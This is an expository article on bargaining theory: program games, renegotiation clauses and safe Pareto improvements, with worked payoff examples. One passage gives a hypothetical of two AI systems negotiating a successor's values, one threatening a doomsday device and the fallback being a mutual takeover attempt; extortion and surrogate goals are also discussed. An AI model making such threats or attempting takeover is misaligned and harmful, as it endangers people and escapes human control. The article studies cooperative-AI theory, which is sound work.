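# Renegotiation programs and conditional fallbacks for avoiding costly disagreement

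## How committed bargainers reach an outcome that neither wants

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory about parties who would all gain from an agreement but disagree about which one to make. Negotiations can break down even when every party knows exactly what the others want, because the parties may commit in advance to incompatible demands. One proposed remedy is a renegotiation program, a bargaining strategy with an added clause under which both sides switch to a less costly outcome if their demands conflict. The proposal comes from the study of games between computer programs that can read one another, and it builds on older work about commitment.

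### Bargaining and commitment

An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no other available outcome would make one party better off without making another worse off. A bargaining problem has several efficient outcomes, each stable once the players settle on it, but the players rank them differently. A familiar example is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. In either of the two outcomes where only one driver swerves, neither regrets their choice, given what the other did. Each driver prefers the outcome in which the other swerves, but if both drive on, they crash.

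The economist Schelling (1980), in an essay that dates back to 1956, asked what settles such cases. His example was two trucks full of dynamite that meet on a road wide enough for one. Many agreements are better for both sides than none, and in any of them at least one side would have accepted less, as the other side knows. The situation alone therefore doesn't determine the outcome, so Schelling looked to tactics, above all giving up one's own freedom to retreat. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price now costs him over $21,000 in all, so the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer has made a credible commitment, one that the other side has reason to believe because breaking it would leave him worse off. It works only if he cannot undo the bet and the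 seller can see it.

Schelling observed that if such commitments were free and instantly visible, the first firm offer would win. This is the reason for the worry about commitment races, in which everyone hurries to commit first. He then considered parties who bargain by letter. A commitment binds when its author signs it, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives, and may by then have signed a letter of its own. If the two letters name incompatible prices, there is no sale, although both parties wanted one. Each party therefore has to guess what the other has signed or is about to sign when deciding whether to sign.

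Later models differ on how lasting such a breakdown must be. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, describes an earlier result by Crawford in which each bargainer privately knows how much it would lose by revoking its commitment. Disagreement can occur, and when large losses are unlikely, every equilibrium carries some chance of it. In Dutta (2023), *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, two players demand shares of a pie. If the demands add up to more than the whole pie, each player either sticks to its demand or backs down and takes a loss that grows with the amount conceded. If both stick, they start again in the next round. In every equilibrium that he considers, they end up dividing the whole pie, perhaps after a delay. But the players have further rounds in which to agree, and they predict each other's strategies correctly. Without these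 two conditions, nothing in the model prevents a lasting breakdown between bargainers who have committed to incompatible shares.

### Programs that read one another

A commitment can also depend on what the other side commits to. In *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues describe a shop that advertises a television at $500 and promises to match any competitor's price. Such conditional commitments need careful wording, because if two shops each promise to undercut the other by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. Their model avoids this problem by letting each commitment depend only on the other commitment (for example, the text of the advertisement), not on the resulting action.

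A program game applies the same idea to software. Each player submits a program that takes the other program's code as input and returns an action in a base game, such as Chicken. If the programs are p₁ and p₂, player 1 plays p₁(p₂) and player 2 plays p₂(p₁). Theorists normally assume that every program halts against every other, so that each pair leads to a definite result.

The standard first example uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. One program for this game is "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise defect". *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) calls it the earliest cooperative solution of this kind and finds it in work by McAfee (1984), Howard (1988), Rubinstein (1998) and Tennenholtz (2004). If both players submit this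 program, the texts match and both cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who deviated gets at most the payoff of mutual defection, which is lower than that of mutual cooperation. Neither player can gain by changing its program alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, which Tennenholtz (2004) called a program equilibrium in *Program Equilibrium*.

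The comparison is purely textual, so a program that behaves identically but has one extra space in its code is treated as different. Some later constructions are less brittle. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), which calls the copy-recognising program CliqueBot, deals with programs that simulate their opponent before choosing.

Tennenholtz also proved a much more general result. A player's threat point is the most it can secure when all the others play to minimize its payoff. A program equilibrium can achieve any payoffs that the players' strategies in the base game can produce, provided each player gets at least its threat point. In the proof, every player submits the same program, which contains the strategies that lead to the target payoffs and, for each player, the strategies that the others use to hold that player to its threat point. If all the submitted programs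 are identical, they play the target strategies. If one player submits a different program, the others play the strategies that hold that player to its threat point.

Code-reading makes cooperation possible where it was impossible before, but it does not remove the old equilibria. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that any equilibrium of the base game becomes a program equilibrium if each action is replaced with a program that ignores its input and always plays that action. Two programs that always defect are therefore still in equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The extra equilibria do little harm there, since the players at least agree that mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection. In a bargaining problem, the players disagree about which outcome is better, and Tennenholtz's template can support any of the outcomes in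 dispute.

### The Scheduling Game

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a small game. Two people each have an AI assistant that negotiates the time of a meeting. The meeting takes place only if both assistants choose the same one of three slots. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff.

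| | Player 2: slot 1 | Player 2: slot 2 | Player 2: slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Meeting at slot 1 or slot 2 is efficient. Meeting at slot 3 is inefficient because moving to slot 1 would raise player 1's payoff from 1 to 3 without lowering player 2's. But slot 3 is still far better for both players than no meeting.

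Suppose the players use Tennenholtz's programs in this game. Player 2 can hold player 1 to an expected 3/7 by choosing slots 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7, because every slot is then worth 3/7 to player 1. Player 1 can likewise hold player 2 to 3/7. All three meetings pay both players more than that, so each can be reached in a program equilibrium, using a different version of the program. If player 1 submits the version that aims at slot 1 and player 2 submits the version that aims at slot 2, the texts differ, so each program treats the other as a deviator and punishes it. Each player then expects 3/7, although either could have had 1 by aiming at the other's slot.

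This is miscoordination, in which each side plays its part of a different efficient equilibrium. The programs can read each other, but only after the players have submitted them, so the players, like Schelling's correspondents, had to choose without seeing what the other side had chosen.

### When beliefs are wrong

Nash equilibrium is a poor tool for studying this failure. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's choice is best against what the other player actually does, which assumes that the players have predicted each other correctly. Kalai and Lehrer (1995), in *Subjective games and equilibria*, objected that the usual equilibrium concepts presuppose objective knowledge of the opponents' strategies, which players often lack. They proposed using the players' own assessments instead.

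DiGiovanni and his co-authors adopt a version of that idea. Player i has a belief βᵢ, a probability distribution over the programs the other player might submit. A pair of programs and a pair of beliefs form a subjective equilibrium if each player's program maximises that player's expected payoff under their own belief, which need not be accurate.

Their definition is looser than the original one. In *Subjective Equilibrium in Repeated Games*, Kalai and Lehrer studied players who meet repeatedly, and also required actual play to match what each player's beliefs predict, so that players never see anything that contradicts their beliefs. Under that condition, and if the players observe each other's actions, behaviour comes close to a Nash equilibrium. Players who submit their programs once, simultaneously, have no earlier rounds to learn from, so there is little reason to impose the condition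 on them. The looser definition is therefore reasonable for a single high-stakes negotiation, but less so for parties with a long history of dealing with each other.

Subjective equilibrium is also very permissive. With enough freedom over beliefs, one can justify a great many strategies, so the fact that a behaviour occurs in a subjective equilibrium is little reason to favour it. DiGiovanni and colleagues accept that the concept is weak. Their positive results meet a more demanding standard, because they hold for every belief that satisfies certain assumptions.

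Three programs that player 1 might submit show how the Scheduling Game goes wrong. "Always slot 1" insists on player 1's own slot, and "always slot 2" gives way. The third, the yielding program, is "slot 2 if the other program is 'always slot 2', otherwise slot 1". It looks more prudent than the other two, giving in to an opponent that insists and taking advantage of one that gives way. Player 2 can submit the mirror image of each. The payoffs are as follows.

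| | Player 2 insists (always slot 2) | Player 2 yields only to "always slot 1" | Player 2 gives way (always slot 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 insists (always slot 1)** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| **Player 1 yields only to "always slot 2"** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Player 1 gives way (always slot 2)** | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

Suppose player 1 thinks that player 2 will submit either the yielding program, with probability q, or "always slot 2", with probability 1 − q. If player 1 insists by submitting "always slot 1", it gets 3 in the first case and nothing in the second, so it expects 3q. If it gives way, it gets 1 in both cases. No other program can earn more than 1 in either case, because the yielding program chooses slot 1 only when player 1's program is exactly "always slot 1", and otherwise chooses slot 2. Insisting is therefore the best choice when 3q exceeds 1, that is, when player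 1 thinks the chance of facing the yielding program is more than one in three. DiGiovanni and colleagues say only that the player must think this "sufficiently likely".

The one-in-three threshold is fairly low, and player 2 faces the same calculation. Suppose each player believes the other will give way with probability one half. Each then expects 1.5 from insisting and a certain 1 from giving way, so both insist. Player 1's assistant goes to slot 1, player 2's goes to slot 2, and both players get 0. The pair of programs is a subjective equilibrium under those beliefs, but it is not a Nash equilibrium, because a player who knew what the other had submitted would switch to the other's slot and get 1.

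The collision can happen between players who are rational and who take each other to be rational, even though each expects the other to be more accommodating than it is itself. Every program in the table is a best reply to some belief about what the opponent will submit. The yielding program is best for a player who expects its opponent either to insist or to give way and cannot tell which, because it earns 1 if the opponent insists and 3 if the opponent gives way, and no program earns more. Giving way is best for a player who is certain that the opponent will insist, and insisting is best against the yielding program. More caution on both sides would not have prevented the collision. If both players submit the yielding program, neither program finds the text it would yield to, so each assistant goes to its own slot and the payoffs are again 0 and 0.

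Slot 3 was open to both players throughout and would have given each a payoff of 1, but neither program contains an instruction to choose it when the players' demands conflict.

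## What a renegotiation clause does, step by step

A renegotiation clause adds an instruction to a player's default program, the bargaining strategy the player would have used anyway. The clause names a less costly outcome, called the fallback. If the other side has no matching clause, the program carries on with its default. The word "renegotiation" is slightly odd here, because the players have already submitted their programs when the clause takes effect and never bargain again.

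### The program line by line

The clause needs a rule that assigns a replacement to each outcome. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this rule a renegotiation function. It is a function rn that takes an outcome of the base game and returns an outcome of the base game, and it has to meet two conditions:

1. For every outcome a and every player i, uᵢ(rn(a)) ≥ uᵢ(a).
2. For at least one outcome a and at least one player i, uᵢ(rn(a)) > uᵢ(a).

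Here uᵢ(a) is player i's payoff from outcome a. The first condition requires that no replacement leave a player worse off than the outcome it replaces. The second rules out functions that never improve anything. If an outcome is efficient, the function can only return an outcome with the same payoffs, because nothing better is available.

In the Scheduling Game, the assistants can choose different slots in six ways. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest a function that maps all six to a meeting at slot 3 and leaves the three possible meetings unchanged. If player 2's program concedes slot 1, this function cannot undo that concession.

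The two default programs are d₁ and d₂, and the two renegotiation functions are rn₁ and rn₂. Player 1's program receives player 2's program, p₂, and proceeds as follows.

1. It checks whether p₂ is also a renegotiation program, meaning a default program with a clause of this same form. If p₂ is anything else, player 1's program plays d₁(p₂), the default's reply to p₂, and stops.
2. If p₂ does have a clause, the program works out what the two defaults would do against each other. The result is the default outcome, â = (d₁(d₂), d₂(d₁)).
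3. It checks whether rn₁(â) = rn₂(â), that is, whether both clauses name the same replacement for this outcome.
4. If they do, it plays player 1's part of the replacement.
5. If they don't, it plays d₁(d₂), player 1's part of the default outcome.

Player 2's program does the same with the roles reversed. When both programs have clauses, they compute the same â and make the same comparison, so they either both switch to the fallback or both stay with their defaults.

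The second step runs only the defaults, which avoids an endless loop. If each program had to run the whole of the other, player 1's program would call player 2's, which would call player 1's again, and so on. Instead, each program recognises the other's clause by its form, extracts the default and runs that. In the third step, the clauses have to agree only about the collision that has occurred.

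### The clause in the Scheduling Game

Suppose both players insist, so that d₁ is "always slot 1", d₂ is "always slot 2" and the default payoffs are 0 and 0.

If both players attach the clause that names slot 3, each program detects the other's clause and computes that the defaults would go to slots 1 and 2. Both functions replace this outcome with a meeting at slot 3. Both assistants go there, and each player gets a payoff of 1.

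Now suppose player 1's clause names slot 3 and player 2's names slot 2. Either meeting would improve on 0 and 0, and player 1 would get 1 from either. But the program only checks whether the two replacements are identical. Because they differ, the assistants follow their defaults and both players get 0. The players now disagree about the fallback, and to reduce this problem they need clauses that accept a set of fallbacks instead of just one.

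If only player 1 has a clause, player 1's program stops at the first step. Against a plain "always slot 2", it goes to slot 1, as it would have without the clause, and the payoffs are still 0 and 0. The clause does not seem to have made player 1 worse off.

Adding a clause can leave both players worse off even if the clause is never used. Suppose player 2 submits the yielding program, which gives way only to the exact text "always slot 1". Without a clause, player 1 would get 3 and player 2 would get 1. If player 1 attaches a clause, its program no longer matches that text, so the yielding program goes to slot 2. Player 1's default goes to slot 1, and both players get 0.

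The problem disappears if player 2's yielding program has its own renegotiation clause, because in the second step it then receives player 1's bare default, which it recognises. It also disappears if the yielding program is written to search player 1's program for the default. DiGiovanni and colleagues make a similar assumption, that players are certain a counterpart who doesn't renegotiate with them will respond to their program as it would to the default alone. The justification is that it would be odd to treat two programs differently when they behave identically towards you. This is reasonable as a claim about motives, but a program that matches text can violate the assumption without having any motive. The yielding program in their own example of miscoordination does so if its code is read literally.

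### Replacing the collision by joint agreement

In the earlier version of the idea, the players adopt the fallback together. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022), imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with large oil reserves. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission whose judgement it trusts more than its own. Each commission can either send the army to demand the desert or refrain. If only one side demands, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both refrain, each gets 1. If both demand, a devastating war follows, and the parliaments have no idea how likely that is.

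The parliaments can agree to have each commission choose between two tokens, "demand" and "refrain", as though it were playing the original game with war as a possible result. Once both commissions have chosen, a table that the parliaments drew up beforehand translates the pair of tokens into real actions. If one token is "demand" and the other "refrain", the country that demanded gets the desert. If both are "demand", the countries act as if both had refrained, and each gets 1 instead of a war. The table changes no other pair, because no alternative would be better for one country without being worse for the other.

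It is important that the commissions choose their tokens as they would have chosen real actions. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives play two games with the same structure in the same way, so the commissions both choose "demand" exactly when they would have gone to war. The renegotiation program does not need this assumption because it runs the two defaults and determines what they would have done.

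The representatives also need two rounds, one to choose and reveal their tokens and one to carry out the result. The added coordination must leave the value of the other outcomes unchanged, and Oesterheld and Conitzer note that it may not do so in Chicken. If drivers win admiration for accepting a grave risk, they lose it under an arrangement that removes the risk.

Where the procedure is available, improvements are easy to find. For each possible outcome, one can use linear programming, a standard and efficient method, to look for a mixture of outcomes that would be better for the players. Oesterheld and Conitzer also study players who can only restrict their representatives' actions and change the payoffs the representatives pursue. Under their assumptions, deciding whether a safe improvement exists is then NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known.

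### Adding the clause alone

Proposing a joint agreement carries little risk. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention contracts that take effect only when every party has signed, so a rejected offer changes nothing. They also describe a version for program games in which each player submits the same text. Under that text, the representative plays the modified game if the other program is identical and otherwise demands with military force.

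Renegotiation programs require less agreement than that. The players' defaults can be entirely different, and neither player has to approve of the other's. They only need to share the form of the clause and the replacement for the collision at hand. But they submit their programs separately, so they have to arrive at the same replacement without signing anything together. Each player also needs its own reason to include a clause, given what it believes about the other.

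DiGiovanni and colleagues compare a program with the clause to the same program without it, against each program the counterpart might submit. If the counterpart has no clause, the player's program follows its default, and the counterpart is assumed to respond as it would have if the player had no clause either, so the payoff is the same. If the counterpart's clause names a different replacement, both sides play their defaults and the payoff is again the same. If the replacements match, the player gets at least as much as it would without the clause. A player whose beliefs satisfy the assumption therefore never expects to do worse by including the clause.

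The conclusion is only that the clause never lowers the player's expected payoff. A player who is sure that no counterpart will name the same fallback is indifferent, so the proof also relies on the assumption that indifferent players include the clause. That assumption seems harmless when writing a clause takes no effort, but even a small effort to write or check it would lead such a player to leave it out.

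### Settling the conflict by lottery or simulated war

A fallback can also imitate the conflict it replaces. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni) calls this variant simulated conflict. The parties bargain as they would have done anyway, and if they fail to agree, they simulate a war and abide by its result. If they know the odds, they can use a lottery instead. For a disputed territory, DiGiovanni and colleagues propose a lottery that gives it to party A with the probability that A would have won the war.

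*The Puzzle of War*, an essay about two fantasy kingdoms, describes a prize worth 10 million gold pieces and a stronger side with a 60 per cent chance of winning a war that would cost it at least 2 million. Suppose the war costs each side exactly 2 million. The stronger side then expects 4 million from fighting (60 per cent of 10 million, less 2 million), and the weaker side expects 2 million. Suppose also that the stronger side has committed to demanding 7 million and the weaker side 5 million, which together exceed the prize by 2 million.

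| Millions of gold pieces | Stronger side | Weaker side |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | 7 | 5 |
| Payoff from accepting the other's demand | 5 | 3 |
| Expected payoff from a real war | 4 | 2 |
| Expected payoff from a lottery with the same odds | 6 | 4 |

The lottery saves each side the 2 million that the war would have cost it. It also preserves the balance of power, because the side more likely to have won the war is also more likely to win the lottery.

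The table also shows why the parties have to keep bargaining as before. Each side does better by accepting the other's demand if the alternative is a real war, because 5 is more than 4 and 3 is more than 2, but does better by holding out if the alternative is the lottery. Parties that reset their demands with the lottery in mind would have less reason to be accommodating and would fail to agree more often. DiGiovanni therefore describes the general aim as making conflict less harmful while committing to bargain as though it were still as harmful as before. The lottery also requires the two sides to agree on the odds, which enemies often fail to do.

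DiGiovanni lists single combat, in which two champions fight and their armies accept the result, as a historical precedent, but warns of important differences. The comparison also shows the weak point of such an arrangement, since the losing army is still there and may decide to fight anyway. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises about behaviour in a game when the other players can detect a broken promise by observing the game. One example is disarmament, a promise not to take certain actions.

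The fallback can itself be a fight. DiGiovanni gives an example in which two AI systems negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50 per cent share in all circumstances. The other demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. The demands add up to 130 per cent, so without renegotiation the device goes off. With renegotiation clauses, both systems make the same demands, but after the refusal each proposes that they both try to take over without using doomsday devices. Because the proposals match, the result is a struggle for power, which is still bad but better for both than the device going off.

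### What the clause is not

A renegotiation clause gives the other side only the fallback, whereas backing down gives it what it demanded. In the Scheduling Game, player 2 gets 3 if player 1 backs down, but only 1 if they both go to slot 3. DiGiovanni considers an AI that demands 60 per cent of a resource but backs down if it finds that the other side's demand is incompatible. Others could exploit this policy by demanding more, so an AI that foresees this may prefer to make its demand unconditional. Asking for less at the outset also gives something away, even to an opponent who would have yielded.

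Agreeing on a fair division beforehand has a different weakness, because parties who think they can win may reject it. The two players in the Scheduling Game could toss a coin between slots 1 and 2, which would give each an expected payoff of 2. But if each is 70 per cent sure that the other will give way, each expects 2.1 from insisting and rejects the coin toss. If each also expects the other to have a matching clause that names slot 3, the expected payoff from insisting rises to 2.4, because the remaining 30 per cent of cases now yield 1 instead of 0. The clause therefore appeals to overconfident players, who are the most likely to collide. They don't have to agree on what would be fair, although they still have to name the same fallback.

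Surrogate goals, which DiGiovanni also discusses, are more closely related to renegotiation clauses. An agent gives its successor an additional goal that the agent itself doesn't care about, such as preserving a worthless statue. The successor responds to a threat against the statue as it would to a threat against something that matters, and gives in just as readily even when the threat against the statue would be slightly easier to carry out. An extorter therefore has a reason to threaten the statue. If the successor refuses and the extorter carries out the threat, the agent's original goal is unharmed. One agent can adopt this policy without a matching clause on the other side, but must do so before the threat is made. A renegotiation clause doesn't change the agent's goals, and it takes effect once the two sides have made incompatible demands.

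Oesterheld and Conitzer have a version of the desert story that works much like a surrogate goal on both sides. The parliaments forbid their commissions to raise an army and tell them to consider a clash between two unarmed leaders as bad as a war, though it is harmless. The commissions then bargain as cautiously as if they might start a war, though they cannot.

Economists usually treat renegotiation as a threat to commitments. In Schelling's example, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 bets a third party $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000 for it. If the seller holds out for $18,000, the buyer can offer the third party $500 to cancel the bet. The third party would accept, because otherwise there would be no sale and he would get nothing. The buyer would still gain $1,500. A seller who foresees this has no reason to accept $16,000, so the bet no longer helps the buyer.

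The same difficulty affects threats in repeated games. Two players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma may sustain cooperation by threatening to defect forever after a single defection. But once someone defects, carrying out the threat hurts both players, so both would rather forgive and start again. If they expect to do that, the threat won't deter defection. Economists therefore look for renegotiation-proof agreements, which the parties will never jointly prefer to abandon.

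A renegotiation clause, by contrast, is part of the commitment from the beginning. If player 2 is willing to yield, player 1 still holds to its demand and gets slot 1, provided that player 2's program recognises the default inside player 1's. The clause removes only the loss that follows when neither side yields.

But that loss was the reason for yielding. Suppose player 1 can count on player 2 to have a matching clause that names slot 3. Giving way now earns player 1 1, whichever of the three defaults player 2 has chosen. Insisting earns player 1 3 if player 2 yields or gives way, and 1 if player 2 also insists. Player 1 therefore no longer gains anything by giving way, and the economists' worry applies to renegotiation programs earlier, when the players choose their defaults.

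## When the clause leaves every party at least as well off

If the players keep the defaults they would have had without a clause, and all of them add the same clause, none of them can end up worse off. A change with this property is called a safe Pareto improvement, or SPI. Despite the name, it may still be risky for a player who makes it alone.

### What counts as a safe Pareto improvement

DiGiovanni and colleagues define SPIs for programs. A transformation f takes each player's original program and returns a new one, which depends only on that player's own original. Let p be the players' original programs, f(p) their new ones, and Uᵢ(p) player i's payoff when the players submit p. The transformation is an SPI if it meets two conditions:

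1. For every combination of original programs p and every player i, Uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ Uᵢ(p).
2. For at least one combination p and at least one player i, Uᵢ(f(p)) > Uᵢ(p).

For example, two parties have 100 to divide, and each submits a demand. If the demands total 100 or less, each party gets what it demanded. Otherwise both get nothing. One possible change is to split the 100 evenly whatever the demands were, and another is to do so only when they total more than 100.

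| Original demands | No change | Always split evenly | Split evenly only after a failed bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 40 | 60, 40 | 50, 50 | 60, 40 |
| 50 and 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| 60 and 60 | 0, 0 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |

Always splitting evenly helps parties who both demand 60, but it takes 10 from a party who demands 60 when the other would have settled for 40. It therefore doesn't leave every party at least as well off, however rare that case is and however fair an even split may seem. Splitting evenly only after a failed bargain meets this requirement. Telling both parties to lower their demands by 10 does not. It turns 60 and 60 into compatible demands of 50 and 50, but it turns 60 and 40 into 50 and 30, which leaves 20 unclaimed and both parties worse off.

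An SPI therefore can't correct a lopsided deal that is already efficient. A party that would have conceded 90 of the 100 still concedes 90.

The test is this strict because Oesterheld and Conitzer wanted a guarantee for people who can't put probabilities on how their representatives will play. Someone who has no idea how likely each row of the table is can't weigh a loss in one row against a gain in another. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's version, the players change the game their representatives play, and the result must be at least as good however the representatives play it. DiGiovanni and colleagues extend the idea to any change in the players' strategies.

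Whether an SPI leaves every party at least as well off depends on what it is compared with. The original theory compares it with telling the representatives to play the true game. But the players could have given their representatives other instructions, and the SPI isn't guaranteed to be better for everyone than those. Oesterheld pointed out this gap, and DiGiovanni restates it in an appendix to *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk. One remedy, which DiGiovanni and colleagues set out to find, is a transformation that is an SPI whatever set of programs the players start from.

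### Why a shared clause passes the test

DiGiovanni and colleagues state in Proposition 1 that any renegotiation function, the rule that assigns a replacement to each outcome, gives rise to an SPI. Each player keeps its original program as the default and adds a clause that uses the same renegotiation function, rn, as the other players. They say the result follows immediately from the definitions.

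Without clauses, any two original programs p₁ and p₂ produce the outcome a = (p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)). With clauses, the default outcome is still a, because the defaults are the original programs. Both clauses contain the same renegotiation function rn, so the players end up at rn(a). By definition, a renegotiation function never returns an outcome that is worse for any player than its input, so the first condition holds.

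The second condition requires a renegotiation function to improve at least one outcome for at least one player. If the players can submit programs that ignore their input, some pair of programs produces that outcome, and the clause then makes at least one player better off. In the Scheduling Game, "always slot 1" and "always slot 2" are such a pair.

The proof does not depend on what the players believe. It assumes that they share a function, but only part of the result needs that assumption. If the two functions differ, the players either switch to a replacement that both functions select or keep the default outcome, and no one ends up worse off than under the default. But if the functions never select the same improvement, the clauses bring no benefit.

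### Safe together, risky alone

Proposition 1 compares the case where no player has a clause with the case where every player does, but a player choosing a program can add a clause only to their own. This difference matters in the earlier example, where the yielding program gives way only to the exact text "always slot 1". Below, player 1 insists on slot 1, player 2 uses the yielding program, and either may add a clause naming slot 3.

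| | Player 2: yielding program alone | Player 2: yielding program with a clause |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: "always slot 1" alone** | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| **Player 1: "always slot 1" with a clause** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

The definition of an SPI compares only the top-left cell with the bottom-right cell, which have the same payoffs. But player 1 has to compare the two rows without knowing which column applies. If player 2 has no clause, player 1 loses the full 3 by adding one.

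DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore treat two questions separately. The first is whether the players are better off *ex post*, once all of them have made the change, which is true by definition. The second is whether each player prefers the change *ex ante*, when it knows only its own beliefs about the others. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists three reasons why a player might not: counterparts that have joined the scheme might bargain more aggressively, counterparts that have stayed out might do the same, and the players might insist on different SPIs.

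### When a player would add the clause by choice

Proposition 2 answers the *ex ante* question under certain conditions. Players may submit programs with or without clauses, and in a subjective equilibrium each player's program is best given that player's own beliefs. If at least one player's program in such an equilibrium has no clause, each player without a clause can add one, keeping its original program as the default, and the result is still a subjective equilibrium under the same beliefs.

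The main premise is the no-punishment assumption. Its two parts both concern programs that do not renegotiate with each other, either because one has no clause or because their clauses don't match.

1. A counterpart's program responds to a player's program with a clause exactly as it would respond to that player's default alone.
2. If the counterpart has a clause, the player's own default responds to the counterpart's program exactly as it would respond to the counterpart's default alone.

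The first part must hold for every program the player thinks the counterpart might submit. The second part applies to defaults the player might use in a subjective equilibrium.

Let d₁ be player 1's program without the clause and r₁ the same program with it. The proof compares how d₁ and r₁ do against each program p₂ that player 1 thinks player 2 might use.

**If player 2 has no clause,** r₁ falls back on its default and plays d₁(p₂), the action d₁ would have played. By the first part of the assumption, p₂ does the same against r₁ as against d₁, so player 1's payoff doesn't change.

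**Player 2 has a clause, but it doesn't match.** Both programs play their defaults against each other, so player 1 plays d₁(d₂) and player 2 plays d₂(d₁), where d₂ is player 2's default. If player 1 had submitted d₁ instead, player 2 would still have played d₂(d₁), because player 1's program would have had no clause. Player 1 would have played d₁(p₂), since d₁ would have taken player 2's whole program, p₂, as input. By the second part of the assumption, d₁(p₂) and d₁(d₂) are the same action, so the payoff again doesn't change.

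**If the clauses match**, player 1 receives the replacement. This is at least as good as the default outcome, which player 1 would have received without its clause, again by the second part of the assumption.

Since r₁ does at least as well as d₁ against every program that player 1 thinks possible, its expected payoff is at least as high. Since d₁ was a best choice, r₁ must be one too. The same argument applies to the other player. Changing one player's program doesn't change the other player's best choices, because in a subjective equilibrium each player responds to its beliefs, not to the program the other actually submitted.

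To see where the gain comes from, suppose player 1 insists on slot 1 in the Scheduling Game and is considering a clause that names slot 3.

| Player 2's program | Probability | Player 1's payoff without a clause | Player 1's payoff with a clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yields to "always slot 1", with or without a clause attached | 50% | 3 | 3 |
| "Always slot 2", no clause | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| "Always slot 2", clause naming slot 2 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
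| "Always slot 2", clause naming slot 3 | 20% | 0 | 1 |
| **Expected payoff** | | **1.5** | **1.7** |

The whole gain of 0.2 comes from the last kind of opponent. In general, the gain equals the probability of a match times the average improvement when there is a match.

A match is harder to get with more than two players, because the clause takes effect only if every player has one and all the clauses name the same replacement. If each of four counterparts independently has a matching clause with probability 80 per cent, the chance that all four do is about 41 per cent.

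The proof works for any fallback, even one that no other player will ever name. Proposition 2 therefore removes a reason to leave the clause out, but it doesn't help the players choose what to put in it.

### How much the premises carry

DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that indifferent players include the clause. They defend this tie-breaking rule by saying that players plausibly prefer strategies that allow more opportunities for coordination, other things being equal. Without the rule, Proposition 2 shows only that an equilibrium with clauses exists, and there may be another without them. If neither player expects the other to have a clause, neither loses anything by leaving it out, and if both do so, their expectations are correct.

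The rule matters much less once a player sees some chance of a match. If a player's payoff would be 1,000 lower in a conflict than under the fallback, even a 1 per cent chance that the clause averts the conflict raises the player's expected payoff by 10. The player would then add the clause even if doing so reduced their payoff by any amount less than 10. A small chance of a match may therefore be enough to justify the clause in the negotiations where a breakdown would be most damaging.

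The no-punishment assumption is more demanding. DiGiovanni and colleagues rely on it to answer the concern that offering a fallback weakens a player's bargaining position. They argue that nobody should treat two programs differently if both behave identically towards them. This is persuasive for a counterpart that looks closely at how player 1's program behaves, but the Center on Long-Term Risk notes that agents might set their demands using coarser information, such as whether the other side uses SPIs at all.

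The proof requires certainty that nobody will react this way, but a player can benefit from the clause without being certain. In the table above, player 1 assigns a probability of one half to opponents that yield whether or not a clause is attached. Suppose some of these opponents yield only to the exact text "always slot 1". Against them, player 1 loses the full 3 by attaching the clause. With a 20 per cent chance of gaining 1 from a match, player 1 still benefits on average, but only if the probability of facing such an opponent is below one in fifteen, or about 7 per cent.

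The second part of the assumption is easier to overlook because it restricts the player's own default. Suppose player 1's default gives way to any program with a clause and insists against any other. Player 2 submits "always slot 2" with a clause that names slot 2. Without a clause, player 1 gives way and gets 1. If player 1 adds a clause that names slot 3, its program sets player 2's clause aside and works out how the two defaults would play against each other. Player 1's default then faces a plain "always slot 2" and insists. The clauses don't match, so the assistants go to different slots and player 1 gets 0. Player 1's default was still a best reply to player 2's program, since no program can get more than 1 against it. The assumption therefore rules out some sensible strategies as well as spiteful ones.

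Even if every premise holds, the availability of clauses can make yielding less attractive. Proposition 2 doesn't capture this effect because it starts from programs that the players chose knowing that clauses were available. Suppose player 1 thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that player 2 will yield to its insistence, with or without a clause, and a 70 per cent chance that player 2 will insist but has a clause naming slot 3. Without a clause of its own, player 1 expects 0.9 from insisting and 1 from giving way, so it gives way. Insisting with a matching clause raises its expected payoff to 1.6. If player 2 insists, it now gets 1 at slot 3 instead of the 3 it would have got if player 1 had given way. The clause is still an SPI, because the definition compares outcomes for the same original programs, and here player 1 has changed its original program.

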